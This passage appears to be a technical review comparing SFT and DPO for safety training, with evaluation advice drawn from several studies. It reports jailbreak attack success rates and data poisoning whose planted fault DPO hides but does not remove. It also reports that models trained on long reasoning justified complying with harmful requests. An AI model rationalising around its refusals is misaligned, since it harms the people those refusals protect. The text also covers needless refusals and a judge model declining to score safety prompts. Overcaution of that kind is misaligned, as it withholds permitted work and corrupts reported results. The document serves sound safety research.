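A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to words that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the reference model with a safer one, for example a model trained with DPO. A word that is 32 times as probable under the safer model as under the reference model gets twice the weight of a word that is equally probable under both.

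The next table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, then Gemma-2-2B. All four methods used the added examples. In the first column, the answer already began with harmful text, so the test measures whether the model could recover.

| Training | Recovery after a harmful start | Automated attack | Attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.7% / 34.6% | 30.7% / 19.0% | 52.1% / 55.4% |
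| SFT | 7.1% / 1.0% | 14.3% / 15.6% | 51.1% / 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 14.8% | 52.1% / 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% / 0.9% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% / 0.5% | 9.3% / 10.3% | 44.7% / 34.7% |

SFT was clearly better than DPO at recovery, but they were about equal against the automated attack. DOOR improved on SFT mainly against that attack, so lowering the probability of harmful answers seems to have helped there. No method gave Llama much protection over several turns, possibly because the training data contained no long conversations.

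Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a harmful opening, DPO made the words of a refusal less probable than they had been before training, which fits their criticism of the loss. But the comparison may put DPO at a disadvantage, because every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the usual starting value for DPO with full fine-tuning. This high rate could also explain why DPO lowered Gemma's score on a common-sense test from 53.6% to 47.8%, compared with 51.3% after SFT.

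The effect on needless refusals is unclear. The paper reports refusal rates of 40–46% on *XSTest* for these four methods and treats lower rates as better. But each rate matches a whole number of refusals out of 450 prompts, the size of the full suite, which includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse. If the rates cover the full suite, a perfect model would refuse 44% of prompts, and a lower rate could mean fewer needless refusals or more harmful answers.

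### DPO and SFT as repairs for one weakness

Some developers put several questions into one prompt to cut computing costs. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused harmful questions less reliably in this format, and compared SFT and DPO as ways to fix this.

Both methods used LoRA and a dataset of 500 examples. SFT trained on the ideal response, which refuses the harmful question and answers the rest. DPO also used an unsafe response as the rejected answer. The test prompts contained more questions than the training prompts, and their questions came from different sources. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

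| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 41.3% / 49.2% | 28.3% / 34.5% |
| SFT | 23.8% / 29.8% | 10.0% / 9.9% |
| DPO | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0.3% |

DPO almost eliminated the weakness, while SFT left more than half of it in Llama and about a third in Phi-4. The DPO models still answered harmless groups of questions about as well as before, so they had not learned to refuse everything in this format.

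The researchers conclude that the problem was the models' weak preference for safe answers in this format, rather than mainly a lack of practice with it. Another explanation is that most of the ideal response answers harmless questions, so most of the SFT loss comes from text the model already writes well. If the rejected response contains the same harmless answers, their effects largely cancel in DPO, and training concentrates on the refusal. Running SFT with extra weight on the refusal would help distinguish these explanations.

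DPO did best in this comparison but worse than SFT in the recovery test. The two studies used different models, learning rates and amounts of training, so they can't establish which loss is better against attacks in general. In both, the successful training included examples of the situation in which the model had failed, so neither result shows how the model would respond to an attack unlike anything in its training data.

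### Whether safety survives further fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues had shown before these studies that later fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training. It is unclear whether safety lasts longer when gained through SFT or through DPO. To find out, researchers would have to train one model with each method on the same safety data, then fine-tune both models on the same new task. None of the studies described here did this.

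Ren and colleagues show that training on data with no harmful content can make a model less safe. Training on mathematics examples with long reasoning made three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning did much less damage, so the mathematics itself was not the main cause.

After training with long reasoning, the models tried to justify helping in 67% of their responses to harmful requests, for example by calling the answer educational. The share was 31% after training without long reasoning and 6% before any training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and had come to treat refusal as an obstacle too.

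These pretrained models had not been through safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how well such training would have held up. But it does suggest that teaching a safe model to reason at length could make it less safe, even if every example is about mathematics.

In Anthropic's experiments, the gains did last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution, then used SFT on high-quality answers, and then ran reinforcement learning. The model kept its advantage over one trained without those documents and answers. However, this was an easy test because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour.

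The results in earlier sections were similarly mixed. Gemini's safety scores barely changed after SFT, whereas Olmo 3 became less safe during DPO. A later stage can also hide a problem. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that DPO on clean data can deactivate a fault planted during SFT, but they say it doesn't eliminate the fault.

Training a model to recover from a harmful start might help it stay safe after later fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the chance that the model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal from 95% to 50%. If the model never recovers after a helpful opening, its harmful-compliance rate rises from 5% to 50%, but if it recovers 90% of the time, the rate rises only from 0.5% to 5%. This assumes that the new training leaves the ability to recover intact, which the studies of recovery did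 not test.

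## Checking a run and comparing methods fairly

A DPO run can reach near-perfect training accuracy without changing the answers the model writes for users, because accuracy is calculated by comparing two recorded answers. Developers therefore need to log several quantities separately and read the model's own answers during training.

### What to watch during training

Training libraries usually report "rewards", which are β times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. With β = 0.1, a reward of +0.5 means the log-probability has risen by 5. The reported accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The table gives common warning signs and the most likely cause of each.

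| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer's log-probability falls while the margin grows | Likelihood displacement | Check what the model now writes, then lower the learning rate or add an SFT term |
| Neither log-probability moves much | Learning rate too low, or too few steps | Train longer or raise the rate |
| The margin grows but the model's answers stay the same | The chosen answers are still too improbable to appear | Run SFT on good answers first |
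| Answers get longer at each checkpoint | Chosen answers are longer than rejected ones | Balance the lengths in the data |
| Answers repeat phrases | Probability has concentrated on a few tokens | Use an earlier checkpoint |
| Answers switch language or contain stray words | Probability has spread to unlikely tokens | Use an earlier checkpoint |
| Refusals rise on harmless prompts too | More caution, not better discrimination | Add harmless prompts that look harmful |

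To spot the last five patterns, a developer needs a fixed set of held-out prompts, which the model answers at every checkpoint under the same sampling settings. The model should also answer a few training prompts, because if it fails on those too, the problem isn't poor generalisation.

### Manacá's three DPO attempts

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a case where the training figures were misleading. The model, from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on Brazilian Portuguese. After general SFT, it refused almost no harmful requests. The team tried DPO three times, twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second.

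The first attempt used recorded pairs from other sources and made no improvement. The second, which was run twice with β = 0.1, used on-policy pairs that ranked a refusal above the harmful answer the model had given. The third used about 28,400 pairs from third parties and, like the first, failed to make the model safe.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
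| Training steps | 24 | 153 |
| Reward of the chosen answers | About 0 | +0.85 |
| Reward margin | About 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Training accuracy | 56% | About 100% |
| Held-out harmful prompts refused | No effect | 0 of 16 |

The second run also produced no refusals on four of its own training prompts. The first-generation model card, *Manacá-1B-Instruct* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), likewise reports that DPO did not change what the model wrote.

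### Why the model still complied

Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's training figures measure the model's probabilities for two fixed answers, not which first token it chooses when it writes freely. If the model starts with a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can widen the gap between those probabilities without changing the first token the model chooses.

The logged rewards support this explanation and make likelihood displacement an unlikely cause. If these rewards follow the usual convention, the log-probability of the chosen refusals rose by 8.5 on average, which makes a refusal about 5,000 times as probable, while that of the rejected answers fell by only 1.8.

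Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens and the gain of 8.5 is spread evenly over them, so each token gains 0.17. If the first word of the refusal starts with a probability of 0.1% and the first word of a compliant answer starts with 90%, the gain raises the refusal's first word only to about 0.12%. The refusal's first word would need to gain 6.8 relative to the compliant answer's first word to become equally likely.

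A DPO margin has no maximum, although the team describes its margin of about 1.0 as perfect. At a reward margin of 1.03, the loss on a pair is still 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start. The run also trained a LoRA adapter at a fiftieth of the learning rate suggested earlier as a starting value, so stronger training might have worked. The result is good evidence that training accuracy can mislead, but it does little to show that DPO can't teach refusals.

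### What safety SFT achieved

The Manacá team then used SFT on refusals, mixed with general instruction data and helpful answers to harmless requests. They needed three versions, each with 1,539 refusal examples, to find a good balance.

| Version | Helpful examples | General examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
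| v3 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Using more general data cut needless refusals by more than half. The helpful examples added in v4 included requests for advice on supporting a friend in crisis, which v3 had sometimes refused.

The team also tested shares of general data from 10% to 60%, changing nothing else. Needless refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then increased to 11.8% at 60%. That increase was only two answers out of 34, with one training run at each setting, so it could easily be chance.

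The final test of v4 used 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. The model refused 97.2% of the harmful prompts (95% interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of the harmless ones. The safest of four other Portuguese models refused 70.6% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. The d′ measure from the safety section is about 3.2 for v4 and 1.9 for the other model, so v4 was better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

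This shows that the model could learn to refuse and that the DPO runs hadn't trained it to do so. It doesn't show that SFT is better than DPO on the same data, because the SFT mixture contained different examples and the two methods had different amounts of training.

### A judge that gave no score

The team used Claude as the judge for a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, which includes six safety prompts. Claude declined to score two of them, whatever the answer. The API returned each refusal as a normal response instead of an error, so the evaluation dropped those prompts and averaged the other four. The same problem affected all eight of the project's earlier reports on this test.

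Missing scores can change a result because they tend to occur on the most sensitive prompts. If a model scored 9 on each of the four scored prompts, but the two missing scores should have been 1, the report would show an average of 9.0 instead of 6.3. The team now prints the number of scored answers beside each average.

Simple refusal detectors can make mistakes too. The one used for v4 marked 6 of the 218 answers to harmful prompts as non-refusals. When the researchers read those six, they found four refusals in unexpected wording and one real failure to refuse. They don't explain how they classified the sixth.

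### Early signs of over-optimisation

Even when DPO changes a model's answers, more training can eventually make them worse. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and two related losses at several strengths, then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

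The best models had neither the highest probability for chosen answers nor the widest margin between chosen and rejected answers. With DPO, the margin often kept growing after about 1,000 steps while answer quality fell. Models whose probability for chosen answers dropped moderately also produced more varied writing and scored better on general prompts.

By contrast, models that gave chosen answers a higher probability did better on tests of factual recall (TriviaQA and Natural Questions). A developer who wants a truthful model may therefore have to stop training earlier than one who wants varied conversation.

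Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in their entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token. During DPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in answer quality. A case with only two tokens shows why this can happen. Suppose the probability of the token in the chosen answer falls from 80% to 50% and then to 20%, while the other token takes the rest. The entropy rises from 0.72 to 1.00, where the two tokens are equally likely, then falls back to 0.72 as the other token becomes the more likely one.

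The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. If that total drops from 99.9% to 99% for every token, the chance that a 100-token answer contains a token outside the top ten rises from 10% to 63%. Such tokens can make a model switch language mid-answer. Shi and colleagues saw this fall mainly with a hinge loss similar to SLiC-HF's, where entropy kept rising.

Log-probabilities had almost no correlation with the average length of either model's answers, so developers need to track length separately. The warning signs also come from tests of general quality, and a model could become less safe before either sign appears.

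### Choosing the settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) show in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* how much a DPO result depends on its settings. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, equivalent to winning 73% of comparisons, and the worst settings did worse than SFT alone.

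The loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide to the best settings. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss scored an average of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the best available choice for chat quality and 1 is the worst. Early rankings of the settings were more useful, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking after about 30% of training, so developers can stop the weakest runs early.

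Settings that worked well on one dataset did not always work well on another. For the two largest models, the settings that worked best on Ai2's Dolci pairs were the worst of the nine combinations tested on UltraFeedback. A comparison between SFT and DPO is therefore fair only if the researchers tune both with a similar number of attempts, using prompts outside the final test. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

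### What to keep equal

Each method should use the same prompts and, where possible, the same answers. Otherwise, differences in the results may come from the data rather than the method, as when Janiak and colleagues compared preference-trained models that had seen safety examples with an SFT model that had not. An SFT model trained on corrected versions of the rejected answers is a useful extra comparison.

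**Compute.** DPO uses more compute than SFT for the same number of passes through the data. A backward pass, which calculates the gradient, uses roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one answer is one unit, SFT on that answer uses about 3 units. DPO uses about 8 per pair of answers, because it trains on both and also runs both through the reference model. To test whether DPO adds anything to SFT, researchers should also continue SFT on the chosen answers for the same amount of compute.

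**Trained weights.** If one method trains every weight and the other uses LoRA, the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of which weights were trained. In Feng and Yang's experiment, the choice between full training and LoRA mattered more than the choice of loss.

**Scoring.** Every model should be scored using the prompt format it learned in training. Before safety SFT, Manacá gave its own tokens an average probability of 66% in its usual format but only 35% in formats it had never seen, where its answers often went off topic. The limit on answer length also needs checking. In the Manacá comparison, a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of answers, so the team repeated the comparison with a limit of 1,024.

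*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows how much strict formatting requirements can affect a ranking. Li trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SFT at 76.4%, DPO at 83.9% and SimPO at 85.8%. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but reading the larger models' answers more leniently would raise SFT's score by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9, leaving them less than a point apart.

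**Repeated runs.** Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can change the result. Two of Li's DPO runs on a model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, then with three runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two methods is about ±4.5 points. Adding more test prompts doesn't remove this source of error.

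Researchers also have to check that repeated runs differ. Li's software did not pass the random seed to the part that shuffled the data, so DPO runs with three different seeds all scored 51.18%. After the correction, DPO's scores varied between runs and averaged 49.1%.

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants, using five runs of each, and found none significantly better. However, ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and still missed the strict significance threshold the study used to correct for so many comparisons. The experiment therefore can't rule out gains of a few points.

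### The OPT-350M comparison

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and the two combined, a choice many developers face. Pant trained versions of OPT-350M, a small model, on HH-RLHF and tested each on 50 prompts for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness. A reward model scored the answers, and Pant reported the share of answers that met fixed thresholds.

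| Model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

According to the abstract, the combination beat every other model on every metric, but the table shows that SFT alone gave more harmless answers. The combination's average harmlessness score before thresholding was −3.68, the lowest of the four models and slightly below the untrained model's −3.60.

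These differences in harmlessness are too small to rank the models. SFT and the combination differ by two answers (24 against 22). The 95% interval around 44% extends about 14 points either way, so it includes all four results.

The comparison also has several problems that more prompts would not solve:

- SFT ran for two passes through the data, DPO for one, and the combination for three in total. The combination may have improved partly because it had more training.
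- DPO used LoRA to save memory, whereas Pant doesn't describe using it for SFT.
- Pant selected the harmful prompts by looking for "kill", "murder" or "rape". These words can appear in harmless questions, and many harmful requests contain none of them.
- The scorer had trained on the same dataset as the models. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) lists HH-RLHF among its training datasets, so it may favour answers in that style.
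- The same scorer measured both qualities, so an empty or irrelevant answer could count as harmful. Pant acknowledges that this may have lowered the untrained model's score.
- Answers stopped after 50 tokens, which could hide harmful or helpful text later on.

A second judge would be especially useful for a model this small. In Mahadik and colleagues' tests, two judges gave similar rankings of DPO settings for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at 0.6 billion their rankings had a correlation of −0.27.

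SFT raised helpful answers from 11 to 28 out of 50, which is the study's clearest result. The gain is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, though the scorer's training may have exaggerated it. The study can't show whether adding DPO helped.

### How many prompts a test needs

The combination's 10-point lead over SFT in helpfulness is a difference of only five answers. All the models answered the same prompts, so the fairest test counts the prompts on which two models differ. Even if the combination had improved five answers and made none worse, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

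Researchers can calculate the necessary number of prompts in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for planning evaluations and comparing models. For two shares p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where n is the number of prompts for each model. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

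| Difference to detect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 56% against 76% | About 85 |
| 56% against 66% | About 370 |
| 56% against 61% | About 1,520 |
| 5% against 2% | About 590 |

With 50 prompts, the chance of detecting a real difference between 56% and 66% is only about 18%. This calculation assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. If both models answer the same prompts and disagree on 30% of them, about 230 prompts are enough to detect the same difference.

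The approximation also becomes unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual error bars don't capture uncertainty adequately below a few hundred prompts. One alternative is the Wilson interval, used by the Manacá team, which works better for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%.

### A short checklist

1. Before training, decide the smallest difference that would change your choice of method, and collect enough test prompts to detect it.
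2. Score the starting model on every test, including harmless prompts that look harmful.
3. Log the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities separately, along with answer length and the entropy of the top ten tokens.
4. At each checkpoint, read the model's own answers to held-out prompts and to a few training prompts.
5. Give each method the same data, similar compute, the same choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the same number of attempts at tuning. Include a model that gets more SFT instead of DPO.
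6. Repeat the final runs with at least three random seeds, and confirm that the resulting models differ.
7. Use a judge that has not trained on your dataset, have people check a sample of its verdicts, and count the answers it failed to score.
8. Publish the number of answers behind each percentage, with an interval.
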